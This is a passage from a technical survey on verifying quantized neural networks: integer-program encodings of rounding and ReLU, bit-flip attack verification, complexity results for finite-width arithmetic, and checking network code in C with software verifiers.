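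Hardware designers have begun to publish the kind of specification needed for an exact formula. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) presents a chip for 8-bit language models in which every operation is a fixed function on integers. The paper specifies the rounding, word lengths, saturation limits and lookup tables. A software model reproduces the chip's output byte for byte, and the designers used it to check each output in a run of t5-small, a small translation model. A bit-vector formula could follow the same specification, but solving it for a model the size of t5-small is far beyond the experiments of 2020 and 2021.

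An exact formula also treats the weights as constants, but a device stores them in memory, where they can change. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) deals with attackers who flip stored bits. For example, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight of 3 (00000011) changes it to −125. A proof for the original weights does not apply to the altered network, so a developer who expects such attacks has to include the possible flips in the formula.

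## Quantized networks as integer programs

An integer program is a set of linear constraints, such as 3x − 2y ≤ 7, in which some variables must take whole-number values. It doesn't break numbers into bits or sums into circuits of adders, as bit-blasting does. Because the weights are constants, a neuron's weighted sum is already linear and takes a single equation. Only the rounding and the activation function need additional constraints.

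### Rounding and ReLU-N as inequalities

Suppose a neuron computes a whole-number sum s and shifts it F places to the right, which divides it by 2ᶠ and rounds down. The result is the only whole number q with

2ᶠq ≤ s ≤ 2ᶠq + 2ᶠ − 1.

For s = 11 and F = 2, the constraints give q = 2 because 8 ≤ 11 ≤ 11. They rule out q = 1, which allows only sums from 4 to 7, and q = 3, which allows only sums from 12 to 15. The same constraints also work for negative sums. For s = −2 they give q = −1, the same result as an arithmetic shift.

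ReLU-N needs switches, which are variables that must be 0 or 1. Let t be the value before the activation function and M the cap, and suppose we know that t lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above M. One switch, a, and a helper variable r encode the lower cut:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ t − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = t. If a = 0, the first and third force r = 0. Another switch, b, applies the cap:

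y ≤ r, y ≤ M, y ≥ r − (u − M)b, y ≥ M·b.

Setting b = 0 gives y = r, and b = 1 gives y = M. A wrong value for either switch, a or b, leaves no solution. For example, suppose l = −7, u = 20, M = 15 and t = 18. Then a = 0 requires r to be at least 18 and at most 0, and b = 0 requires y to be at least 18 and at most 15. Both are impossible, so a and b must be 1, and y is 15.

### Why tight bounds shorten the search

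A solver for integer programs first drops the whole-number requirement, leaving a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. If the linear program has no solution, the integer program has none either. If the solution sets a switch to a fraction such as 0.3, the solver splits the problem into one case with that switch at 0 and another with it at 1, and repeats the procedure on each. A network with 1,000 switches has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so in practice the solver finishes only if it can discard large groups of them early.

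The bounds l and u determine how early that happens. At t = 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but if a may be a fraction, the constraints r ≤ 20a and r ≤ 7(1 − a) allow r to reach 140/27, or about 5.2. If we know only that t lies between −1,000 and 1,000, r can reach 500. The linear program then has many solutions that no actual input produces, and the solver has to split repeatedly to eliminate them. If the bounds show that t is never negative, a must be 1 and the switch disappears, much as dead branches disappear from a bit-vector formula.

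### Exact constraints and approximate solvers

The constraints are exact, but most solvers use floating-point arithmetic. They accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small tolerance, typically around 10⁻⁶, and binary variables that are only nearly 0 or 1. Suppose an engineer has no good bound on a neuron's output r and uses u = 1,000,000. If the solver sets the binary variable a to 0.000001 and treats it as 0, the constraint r ≤ u·a still allows r = 1, although the neuron should be off.

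A test run exposes a false counterexample of this kind, but a false "no solution" is more dangerous. It can occur when rounding errors make the solver discard a case that contains a real violation. Attackers can build networks to exploit such errors.

The way we write the rounding affects the risk. In the whole-number form above, any wrong q violates a constraint by at least 1. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, divide first and use

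s/2ᶠ − offset ≤ q ≤ s/2ᶠ.

They prove that this gives the right q for any offset of at least 1 − 2⁻ᶠ and less than 1. For s = 55 and F = 2, the quotient is 13.75, and an offset of 0.75 leaves only q = 13. To avoid choosing an offset for each shift, they recommend 1 − 2⁻²ᴮ for a whole network of B-bit numbers. This is correct in exact arithmetic but leaves little room for solver tolerances. If the quotient is exactly 13, the wrong answer 12 violates the constraint by only 2⁻²ᴮ. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, that violation is about 15 times the tolerance at 8 bits but slightly less than the tolerance at 10 bits, where a solver might accept 12.

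### Integer programs against bit-vector solvers

Mistry and colleagues presented their encoding at EMSOFT 2022, a conference on embedded software. They solved the integer programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and compared the results with those of two bit-vector encodings. The table shows the numbers of problems left unsolved. For comparison, the last row uses the encoding of Henzinger and colleagues with its interval analysis, and the other rows use an earlier encoding by Baranowski and colleagues.

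| Problems | Bits | Integer program, one thread | Integer program, eight threads | Bit-vector solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 on four MNIST networks | 8 | 25 | 0 | 315 |
| 81 TwinStream networks | 8 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| four properties of 45 ACAS Xu networks | 8 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 800 on digits and clothing | 6 | 0 | not run | 288 |

In the last row, the integer program was on average 15 times faster on the digits and 8.5 times faster on the clothing images, though Mistry and colleagues note that their set-up differed slightly from the earlier one. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, however, the integer program left many more problems unsolved, although it was 2.5 times faster on those it solved. They suspect that the solver got stuck in an unproductive part of the search. Running several copies with different settings halved the number of timeouts, which fits this explanation but does not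 prove it.

Word length affects running time much less for integer programs than for bit-vector solvers. In one test, the bit-vector solver timed out on everything beyond 4-bit numbers, while the integer program's running time stayed fairly stable. Gurobi stores every variable as a 64-bit floating-point number, so a longer word changes only the bounds. Mistry and colleagues therefore suggest using the encoding to search for the shortest word length at which a network is robust. The search must check each length separately, because a network can be robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9.

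The paper's encoding assumes that values that are too large saturate. The paper describes wrap-around as difficult to express, but one more integer variable k is enough. In a signed 4-bit register, a value t is stored as v, where t = v + 16k and −8 ≤ v ≤ 7, so t = 10 gives k = 1 and v = −6. The limits in the paper's worked examples also need correcting before reuse, because the examples clip 8-bit numbers to between −256 and 255, which is a 9-bit range. The paper's general formula gives the correct limits of −128 and 127.

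### One switch for every output value

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, published a different integer encoding in the same year, and both groups describe theirs as the first. QVIP gives each neuron a switch for every value it can output. With 6-bit outputs, that means 64 switches, v₁ to v₆₄, exactly one of which is 1. In their example, a neuron computes z = (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 and rounds to the nearest whole number from 0 to 63. The constraints are

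- v₁ + … + v₆₄ = 1
- y = 0·v₁ + 1·v₂ + … + 63·v₆₄
- z < 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + … + 62.5v₆₃ + Kv₆₄
- z ≥ 0.5v₂ + 1.5v₃ + … + 62.5v₆₄ − Kv₁

where K is a very large number. For inputs 10 and 2, z is 3.125. Only v₄ can be 1, since it requires z to be at least 2.5 and less than 3.5, and so y is 3.

The encoding uses four constraints per neuron at any word length, but the number of binary variables doubles with each bit. An interval analysis removes the variables for values that a neuron cannot reach. On networks with 858 to 894 neurons and 4 to 10 bits, QVIP was about a hundred times faster than the tool of Henzinger and colleagues, and it handled changes of up to 30 per pixel.

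Zhang and colleagues also computed the largest change to an image that a network is robust to. A network that is robust to changes of up to 12 is also robust to smaller ones, so the tool can halve the range of candidates with each query. Among networks trained with quantization-aware training, those with more bits were much more robust but about equally accurate.

### PyTorch's arithmetic

Both encodings of 2022 use plain fixed-point numbers, whereas common software libraries use a more flexible scheme. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, encoded the version in PyTorch. It stores a real number g as the whole number nearest to g/s + z, where the scale s is a real number and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. With s = 0.1 and z = 10, the number 3.7 becomes 47. A neuron with input x, weights w and output y first computes

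ŷ = z_y + (s_w s_x/s_y) · Σ(wᵢ − z_w)(xᵢ − z_x) + b,

then rounds ŷ to the nearest whole number and clips it, for example to between 0 and 255. The constraints for the rounding are

y − ŷ ≤ 0.5 and ŷ − y ≤ 0.5 − ε.

Without the small constant ε, both 2 and 3 would be valid roundings of 2.5. Solvers usually do not support strict inequalities, so the encoding uses ε instead. The sum is a whole number in a limited range, so ŷ takes only finitely many values, and a small enough ε excludes no correct results. But if ε is smaller than the solver's tolerance, it has no effect.

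The constraints round 2.5 up to 3. PyTorch's rounding function rounds ties to the nearest even number, in this case 2, so the encoding is not quite as precise as Huang and colleagues say. Exact ties should be rare when the scales are arbitrary real numbers.

Their tool, EQV, tries to avoid solving the integer program by using a gradient-based search to look for a counterexample and a bound analysis, built into the verifier Marabou, to try to prove the property. The slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the search uses the slope of y = x instead while keeping the rounded values. If neither method succeeds, EQV solves the integer program, using the bounds to remove switches. EQV handled networks more than twice as large as earlier tools could, and in some cases it was up to 100 times faster than the integer program alone.

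### A network and its quantized copy

A developer who already trusts a network may only want to know whether quantization changes its decisions. One approach is to bound the error that quantization adds to the outputs, as *QEBVerif* (2022) does, and then apply the score rule. The alternative is to encode both networks in one integer program with a shared input and search for an input on which their decisions differ.

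*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents CoMPAQt, a tool that compares a quantized network with the original over all inputs. For each class c, it computes a bound d_c, the largest margin that the quantized network gives c on any input that the original assigns to another class. If the quantized network later chooses c with a margin above d_c, the original must also choose c. The device can check the margin without running the original.

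One of their examples uses 4-bit numbers in steps of 1/15. When one of the network's two inputs is fixed at 0 and the other is x, class A's score is max(0, 0.9x − 0.63) and class B's score is always 0.01. The quantized copy stores the weight 0.9 as 14/15 and rounds both x and class A's score to multiples of 1/15.

| x | x after rounding | Score of A, original | Score of A, quantized | Original class | Quantized class | Quantized margin |
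|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11/15 | 0 | 0.067 | B | A | 0.057 |
| 0.75 | 11/15 | 0.045 | 0.067 | A | A | 0.057 |
| 0.80 | 12/15 | 0.090 | 0.133 | A | A | 0.123 |

The networks disagree from x = 0.70 to about 0.711, where the quantized margin is always 0.057, so d_A is 0.057. At 0.80 the margin exceeds the bound, which guarantees that the original also chooses A. At 0.75 the networks agree, but the margin does not exceed the bound, so the device cannot confirm that they do.

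An exact program for two full networks would be too slow, so CoMPAQt lets each rounded value lie anywhere within half a step of the unrounded one. This over-approximation can make d_c too large but never too small. The tool also adds constraints that limit how far each quantized neuron can be from its counterpart in the original, because without them the two networks are only loosely linked in the program. In one test at 16 bits, these constraints alone reduced the average bound from 5.54 to 0.23.

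To use the bounds, the device runs the 8-bit network first. If the margin is too small, it moves on to a 12-bit or 16-bit version, and finally to the original network. The device therefore always returns the class that the original network would give. For networks quantized after training, the bounds certified on average 54.7% of the test inputs at 8 bits, 90.4% at 12 bits and 99.2% at 16 bits. For one MNIST network at 8 bits, they certified only 14%, although the 8-bit and original versions agreed on 98.7% of the test images.

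If multiplying two B-bit numbers takes B² units of computation, this scheme needed about a quarter of the floating-point network's computation when it started from 8 bits. That figure is calculated, not based on measured running time, and the device has to store every version of the network. The networks were also small, and most had two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

In 10,000 simulated aircraft encounters, the scheme always produced the same flight path as the original networks. Plain 8-bit copies deviated by an average of 72,104 feet (about 22 kilometres), and 16-bit copies by 4,669 feet. Small disagreements add up because each manoeuvre changes all later inputs. The scheme also reproduces any mistakes the original networks make, so matching their flight path does not guarantee safety.

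CoMPAQt models the original network with real numbers, so its guarantee strictly applies only to that idealized network, not to the floating-point version. Another variant replaces the longer word lengths with several separately trained low-precision networks. It guarantees only that, when the second network's output has a large enough margin, it matches the output of that network's own original, which may differ from the output of the first network's original. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen suggest using the bounds to choose a word length for the whole network, but leave this to future work.

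### When an attacker flips a stored bit

An attacker can change stored weights with Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses rows of memory cells until charge leaks and flips bits in a neighbouring row. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* presents BFAVerifier, which checks whether a network keeps a property whichever stored weight or bias the attacker changes. By default, the attacker can flip up to a fixed number of bits in one weight or bias.

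The paper's example is an 8-bit weight of 85, stored as 01010101. A single flip can turn it into one of eight numbers:

| Place value of the flipped bit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | sign bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weight | 84 | 87 | 81 | 93 | 69 | 117 | 21 | −43 |

Flipping the sign bit shifts the stored value by 128 steps. In this scheme, a step is the largest absolute value among the layer's weights and biases, divided by 127. One flip can therefore move a weight by slightly more than that largest absolute value. Only the weights and biases are stored as integers, and the device converts them back to floating point before calculating.

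Checking each altered network separately takes too long. If the attacker can flip up to four bits, an 8-bit weight has 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 possible new values, and a network with 129,900 weights and biases has about 21 million altered versions. BFAVerifier instead replaces one weight at a time with an interval and extends DeepPoly's linear bounds to cover that interval. For a weight of 85 and a single flip, it uses the interval from 21 to 117 and checks the value −43 separately.

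Separating the weights by sign tightens the bounds. If the neuron value that the weight multiplies lies between 1 and 2, the product lies between 21 and 234 for positive weights and between −86 and −43 for negative ones. A single interval for the weight would also allow products around 0, which no flip can produce. If an interval is still too wide for a proof, the tool halves it and tries again. In a test on 8-bit networks, this analysis took 14.8 hours of computing on graphics processors, compared with 488.2 hours for checking the altered networks one by one, and it proved at least as many weights safe.

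Weights that the analysis cannot prove safe go to an integer program. It has one switch for each value that an attack can produce. For the example weight and a single flip, the altered weight is

w = 85 − δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 4δ₃ + 8δ₄ − 16δ₅ + 32δ₆ − 64δ₇ − 128δ₈,

and exactly one switch among all the remaining weights must be 1. The program then looks for an input and a flip that together change the classification. It counts a tie as a change if the rival class comes earlier in the list. This fallback makes the method complete for ReLU networks, at least on paper.

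The smaller MNIST networks had three or five hidden layers of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 problems on them. The table shows results for the 8-bit networks when the attacker can flip one bit but cannot change the image. There were 20 images per network.

| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Proved by the bounds | Proved by the integer program | Attack found |
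|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 8,280 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 26,620 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 47,360 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 8,500 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 28,480 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 52,460 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The analysis had proved at least 99.2% of each network's weights and biases safe, but an attacker needs only one unsafe weight, and flipping a single bit could change the classification in 69 of the 120 cases. The paper concludes that larger networks tend to resist such attacks better, but the last row is a clear exception.

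On 8-bit ACAS Xu networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, BFAVerifier found an attack in 133 of 165 problems, proved 14 safe and ran out of time on 18. All of these properties had held before the attack. It proved a much larger share of problems safe on two larger MNIST architectures, which had three and five hidden layers of 100 neurons and up to 129,900 weights and biases. Of 720 problems at 4 and 8 bits, the bounds proved 592 safe and the integer program another 20, and the tool found attacks in 20. The other 88, all at the largest image change tested, timed out after an hour. With 512 or more neurons per layer, BFAVerifier could not finish within the hour, and one such problem took about 14 hours.

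An unfinished run is still useful, because every vulnerable weight is among those that the bounds could not prove safe. In most of these tests, these weights made up less than 1% of the network. A developer can protect them, for instance with error-correcting memory, and leave the rest as they are.

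## How hard verification is when numbers have finite width

Solvers take much longer on exact encodings of quantized networks than on idealized networks of the same size, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Complexity theory approaches such questions by sorting problems according to how the necessary time or memory grows with the length of the problem's description. Three classes matter here:

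- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXPTIME contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that may be exponentially long and takes exponential time to check.

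PSPACE contains NP, and NEXPTIME contains PSPACE. NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP, and most researchers expect PSPACE to be larger than NP too. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For verification, a "yes" answer means that a counterexample exists.

### Idealized networks and linear properties

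Verifying ReLU networks with real-valued arithmetic and linear constraints on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. The original proof, published with the verifier Reluplex in 2017, used a counterexample as the certificate for membership in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that this proof has a gap because a real number can have infinitely many digits and the proof gave no bound on the length of the counterexample.

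They fix this by guessing which ReLUs are active, that is, which ones pass their input on. Only linear constraints then remain, as in Marabou's case splits, and a computer can solve the resulting linear program in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, which gives the missing bound. The argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is fixed. Verifying a network with ten ReLUs takes at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has.

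The hardness proof makes a network imitate a formula whose clauses have three literals each. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause p ∨ ¬q ∨ r becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Real inputs could also take values such as ½, so the network needs a test for these. For x between 0 and 1, the expression ½ − |x − ½| is zero only at 0 and 1, and two ReLUs can compute the absolute value. Sälzer and Lange prove that networks with a single hidden layer and one output are already hard to verify.

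These constructions use only constants such as 0, ½ and 1. As Alsmann and colleagues note, the same reduction therefore works in any fixed-width arithmetic with enough bits to count the clauses. So quantization does not make verification easy, but it was an open question whether quantization makes verification harder.

### Truth tables in very long words

Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying quantized networks against bit-vector properties is PSPACE-hard. The properties in their theorem combine words with bitwise "and", "or" and "not" and test them for equality. Without a network, deciding whether such a formula has a solution is only NP-complete.

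The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as

∀u₁ ∃e ∀u₂: (u₁ ∨ e) ∧ (¬u₁ ∨ ¬e ∨ u₂).

This formula is true if for every u₁ there is an e such that, for every u₂, both clauses hold. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. To prove this one true, we need a truth table that gives e for each u₁. Setting e = 1 when u₁ = 0 and e = 0 when u₁ = 1 works.

The translation turns each variable into a word with one bit for every combination of the universal variables, those marked ∀. With k universal variables, the words have 2ᵏ bits. In the example they have four:

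| Word | u₁u₂ = 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₁ ∨ e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬u₁ ∨ ¬e ∨ u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bitwise operations evaluate the clauses for all combinations at once, and the formula is true if some permitted word for e gives all ones. Since e must not depend on u₂, its word must have the pattern abab. If the formula began with ∃e instead, the word would be a single bit repeated four times. Then 0000 would fail the first clause in the first column, and 1111 would fail the second clause in the second column, so the formula would be false.

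With 30 universal variables, each word has 1,073,741,824 bits. The translation stays short because the verification problem only has to specify this length as a number, which takes 31 binary digits.

The property cannot spell out such long words, and bitwise operations cannot relate one position to another. The network does this work with shifts and sums:

- **All ones.** The network outputs an input word x, x shifted right by one place, and x shifted by 2ᵏ − 1 places, which leaves only the top bit. The property requires the top bit to be 1, and every other bit to be 1 if its left neighbour is. Only the word 1111 passes.
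- **Universal variables.** For u₁, the network shifts 1111 by one place and by two places and subtracts, which gives 0111 − 0011 = 0100. Adding a copy shifted by two places gives 0101. In longer words, each such step doubles the number of copies, so fewer than k steps fill the word.
- **Existential variables.** A second input word holds the truth table for e followed by zeros, here 1000, and the property enforces the zeros. Adding a copy shifted by two places gives 1010.

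The proof's appendix misprints some shift lengths, but the construction works with the ones used here. Each variable needs at most 2k + 4 neurons, so the whole problem has polynomial size. Any input that satisfies the final condition contains truth tables that prove the quantified formula.

Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the additional hardness comes from the quantized network, since the property language alone is in NP. They also suggest that the theorem helps explain why tools for quantized networks lag behind those for idealized ones.

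### Where the extra hardness comes from

Alsmann and colleagues disagree. In their view the jump from NP to PSPACE is due to the richer property language, because it disappears when the properties are linear. They also ask whether the network arrives already quantized, or with rational weights and a separate instruction about the arithmetic to use:

| Network | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
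|---|---|---|
| idealized | NP-complete | not considered |
| already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| width given separately, fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| width given separately, floating point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| width given separately, general floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

An already quantized network has its weights written out at full width, so an input value is no longer than a weight, and a counterexample is a short certificate for either kind of property. A counterexample can be much longer than the problem description if the network has short weights, such as 5 and ½, and the width is specified separately as a binary number. Specifying a width of 1,000,000 bits takes only 20 binary digits, but a single input value takes a million. If the width had to be written in unary, as a row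 of a million marks, the problem would be in NP again.

An older result about bit-vector formulas shows what the network contributes. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*, start from bitwise operations and equality, write the width in binary, and add shifts:

| Shifts allowed | Complexity |
|---|---|
| none | NP-complete |
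| by one place | PSPACE-complete |
| by any constant | NEXPTIME-complete |

Without shifts or carries, the bit positions in a word don't affect one another. One position is enough to show that two words differ, so the solver can keep only a few positions and shrink a million-bit word to roughly the length of the formula. A shift by one place connects neighbouring positions, so the solver can no longer shrink words this way. Carries in addition and in multiplication by constants also connect positions, but these operations don't take the problem beyond PSPACE.

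Henzinger and colleagues are therefore right that the network adds something the property language lacks. But this matters only when a property can inspect individual bits of words exponentially longer than the problem's description, so the jump to PSPACE needs both bit-vector properties and a width written in binary. The proof uses rounding only to shift these long words, so the jump does not come from coarse rounding, which is what people usually mean by quantization.

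The two papers also measure the size of a network differently. Henzinger and colleagues store the length of a shift as a number, so a shift by 2ᵏ − 1 places takes k bits. Alsmann and colleagues write weights as fractions, so the same shift needs a weight whose denominator has 2ᵏ binary digits. The 2021 proof therefore does not apply directly to their setting, but its conclusion still holds there because Fröhlich and colleagues build the same words using only one-place shifts. A neuron with weight ½ that rounds down performs such a shift.

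Verification in the 2021 setting of Henzinger and colleagues is NEXPTIME-complete, so it is probably harder than PSPACE. It is NEXPTIME-hard because the network can shift words by any distance and the property can combine them bit by bit, which is the NEXPTIME-complete case in the table of shifts. Henzinger and colleagues give the matching upper bound.

### Reading numbers one bit at a time

Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification with fixed-point numbers is in PSPACE by building an automaton that reads the input and output words together, from the lowest bit upwards, and checks that the output is what the network computes from the input. For the neuron y = 5x, the automaton multiplies the current bit of x by 5 at each step and adds the carry. The lowest bit of the result must equal the current bit of y, and the remaining bits become the new carry.

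| Bit of x | Old carry | 5 × bit + carry | Bit of y | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bits of y are 1111, or 15. The carry never exceeds 4 however many bits x has, so the automaton's memory does not grow with the word length.

For a whole network, the automaton's state consists of the current position, the carries of all neurons, and a few guesses. The automaton starts by guessing which ReLUs are active and how each sum will round. It checks the ReLU guesses when it reaches the sign bits, and keeps a record of the discarded fractions to check the rounding. A second automaton checks the property. If the property is an equation between two words, this automaton needs only the position and one bit that records whether the words have agreed so far.

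The combined automaton has exponentially many states, but each state has a short description. A program can therefore search for an accepting run in polynomial memory by storing only a few states at a time. When numbers have a million bits, a weight such as 1/3 is too long to write out, so the program computes each binary digit when it needs it. The proof covers this step briefly and should give more detail, because one digit of a product depends on all the lower digits of both factors.

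Floating-point numbers cause a different difficulty because their significands must be aligned before addition. The machine shifts the significand of the smaller number to the right by the difference between the exponents. If the difference is 200, the automaton has to combine bits that are 200 places apart and store all the bits in between. This is acceptable when the exponent width is constant, as with the usual 8-bit exponent, where the difference is always below 256. If the exponent width is part of the problem, the difference can be exponentially large in that width, and the states no longer have short descriptions.

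For general floating point, Alsmann and colleagues therefore show only that the problem is in NEXPTIME, by guessing an exponentially long input and running the network on it. They leave open whether it is also NEXPTIME-hard. The NEXPTIME result for long shifts makes hardness plausible but does not prove it, since aligning exponents is also a long shift.

### Short certificates and rounding

When the width is given separately, the inputs can be exponentially long, but the NP result for linear properties still requires a short certificate. Alsmann and colleagues get this certificate from linear programming. Once the active ReLUs are fixed, they treat the network as linear, so if there is a solution, there is also a short one.

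This assumes that the network does not round between layers. Suppose a network with f fractional bits receives a non-negative input x and outputs x together with y, which is x/2 rounded down to a multiple of 2⁻ᶠ. The linear condition is x − 2y > 0. Without rounding, x − 2y is always 0, so the condition has no solution, but with rounding it holds whenever the last bit of x is 1. For example, if f = 4 and x = 1/16, then x/2 is 1/32, which rounds down to 0, so x − 2y is 1/16.

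If f is 1,000,000, every solution has a million digits after the binary point, even though the network and the condition fit on one line. The bound from linear programming does not cover these solutions. The theorem may still be true, since the solution 2⁻ᶠ can be written briefly as a power of two, but a proof would need a bound that accounts for rounding. This problem does not affect the NP results for already quantized networks, because their inputs are short.

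### Graph networks with three-bit numbers

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as the accounts in a social network and the links between them. Each node holds some numbers, and each layer updates them using the node's own numbers and the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, consider properties that must hold in every possible graph, such as "every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute is classified as a bot".

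In one of their examples, an account's bot score is ReLU(x/125), where x is the number of messages it sends per minute, and the property requires a score of at least 0.9 when x is 100 or more. Their method constructs a counterexample in which an account with 100 messages per minute, and thus a score of 0.8, is linked to four accounts with 250 each.

The hardness comes from the number of possible graphs, not from long words. The width is written in unary, and the proof needs only three bits per number. In a network with 30 layers, a node's output can depend on nodes up to 30 links away. If every node links to two others, there can be more than a billion nodes at that distance. These links can form a tree that represents a quantified Boolean formula, with one level for each variable and a branch for each of its values.

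PSPACE is enough because the search can explore the tree one branch at a time, reusing the memory. If the number of layers is fixed and the number of neighbours is small, the whole tree is a short certificate, so finding a counterexample is in NP. Sälzer and colleagues also say that the problem in the 2021 theorem is presumably in NP when the width is given in unary.

Verification is harder still for some other graph networks. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) places it at the level of NEXPTIME for networks in which each layer also sums over all the nodes in the graph. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (2026) gives a NEXPTIME lower bound for networks that sum only over neighbours, when the number of neighbours is bounded.

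### Complexity classes and solver times

In practice, a short formula with binary-coded widths can become very large when bit-blasted. In *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width*, Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere wrote a 138-byte formula for checking whether x + y can differ from y + x for words of a million bits. With most simplifications switched off, bit-blasting turned it into a 1-gigabyte file of clauses.

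But they also prove that a family of problems stays in NP if the widths grow at most polynomially with the number of variables and constants. Real quantized networks easily meet this condition, because they have thousands of weights and even their longest sums usually fit into 32 bits. The PSPACE theorem therefore cannot explain why solvers struggled with 6-bit digit classifiers. In those experiments, removing dead branches from the formulas made a large difference without changing the complexity class.

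Alsmann and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their results. Because linear properties stay in NP, they expect sound tools for quantized networks to be feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with tools for idealized ones. This is too optimistic, because one NP-complete problem can be much harder to solve in practice than another, even though each can be translated into the other in polynomial time.

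Verifying a linear property of an idealized network without ReLUs takes one linear program. If the inputs must be 0 or 1, however, the constraint p + (1 − q) + r ≥ 1 expresses the clause p ∨ ¬q ∨ r, so input constraints alone can make the problem NP-hard. Similarly, once a solver has decided which ReLUs are active in a network that has them, the idealized problem is a linear program, but the quantized one is still an integer program.

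Worst-case results can also overstate how hard a problem is. An aircraft network with five 8-bit inputs has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible inputs, however many layers it has, so the time to try them all grows only in proportion to the time for a single run.

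## Neural network code in C under software verifiers

The encodings so far start from a mathematical description of the network. But a small device runs a program, usually written in C, that may not match the description. Software verifiers take the program itself as input and check whether any run of it can violate a stated condition. They are general tools, also used on code such as device drivers.

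### What the program adds

Unlike the network's description, a C program specifies the number type of every variable, such as `float` or `int`, and the order of every sum. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the usual exchange format for trained networks, does not fix this order. A converter from ONNX to C has to choose one, and a proof about the C code covers only that choice. If the compiler is allowed to reorder floating-point sums, the proof may not cover the compiled program. Processors that add in varying orders cause a further problem, described in the section on floating-point failures.

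Activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh use the C maths library, `math.h`. The IEEE 754 floating-point standard recommends correctly rounded results for these library functions, but the C99 standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation. The same C file can therefore produce different network outputs on two devices, so a verifier has to assume one library or allow for several.

To catch memory errors, a verifier also needs a model of how the program allocates, accesses and frees memory. For example, a layer that reads one element past the end of its weight array computes something that isn't in any description of the network.

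### Unrolling loops

A bounded model checker is a software verifier that copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and turns the result into a formula. The following code computes one neuron with weights 2 and −3, whose two inputs can each be 0 or 1:

```
int s = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
    s = s + w[i] * x[i];
int y = s < 0 ? 0 : s;
assert(y <= 2);
```

The checker copies the loop body twice and gives `s` a new name at each assignment, so that every statement becomes an equation. It then negates the assertion:

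- s₁ = 0 + 2x₀
- s₂ = s₁ − 3x₁
- y = ite(s₂ < 0, 0, s₂)
- ¬(y ≤ 2)

For `int`, the constraints are over bit-vectors. For `float`, every operation includes rounding, so the circuits must also align and round significands. In this example, the sum can only be 0, 2, −3 or −1, so y is 0 or 2. The formula therefore has no solution, so the assertion holds.

Two copies are enough because the loop always runs twice. In a trained feed-forward network all layer sizes are constants, so every loop has a known length and the checker can unroll the whole program. It can confirm that it has made enough copies by asserting that each loop has finished after its last copy. No fixed number of copies is enough for systems that run without end, which the next section covers. Full unrolling makes formulas large. For example, a layer that connects 784 pixels to 64 neurons becomes 50,176 multiplications.

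To state a property, the developer gives each input an arbitrary value, restricts it with `assume`, and puts the required output in an `assert`. The command `assume(c)` discards every run in which c is false.

### SoftSign near 15

The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases over the real numbers. Manino and colleagues wrote a short C program that takes two arbitrary finite floats and asserts that the larger one never has the smaller SoftSign. The assertion fails because the function returns 0.9375 at 15.0 but about 0.93749994 at about 15.00000286.

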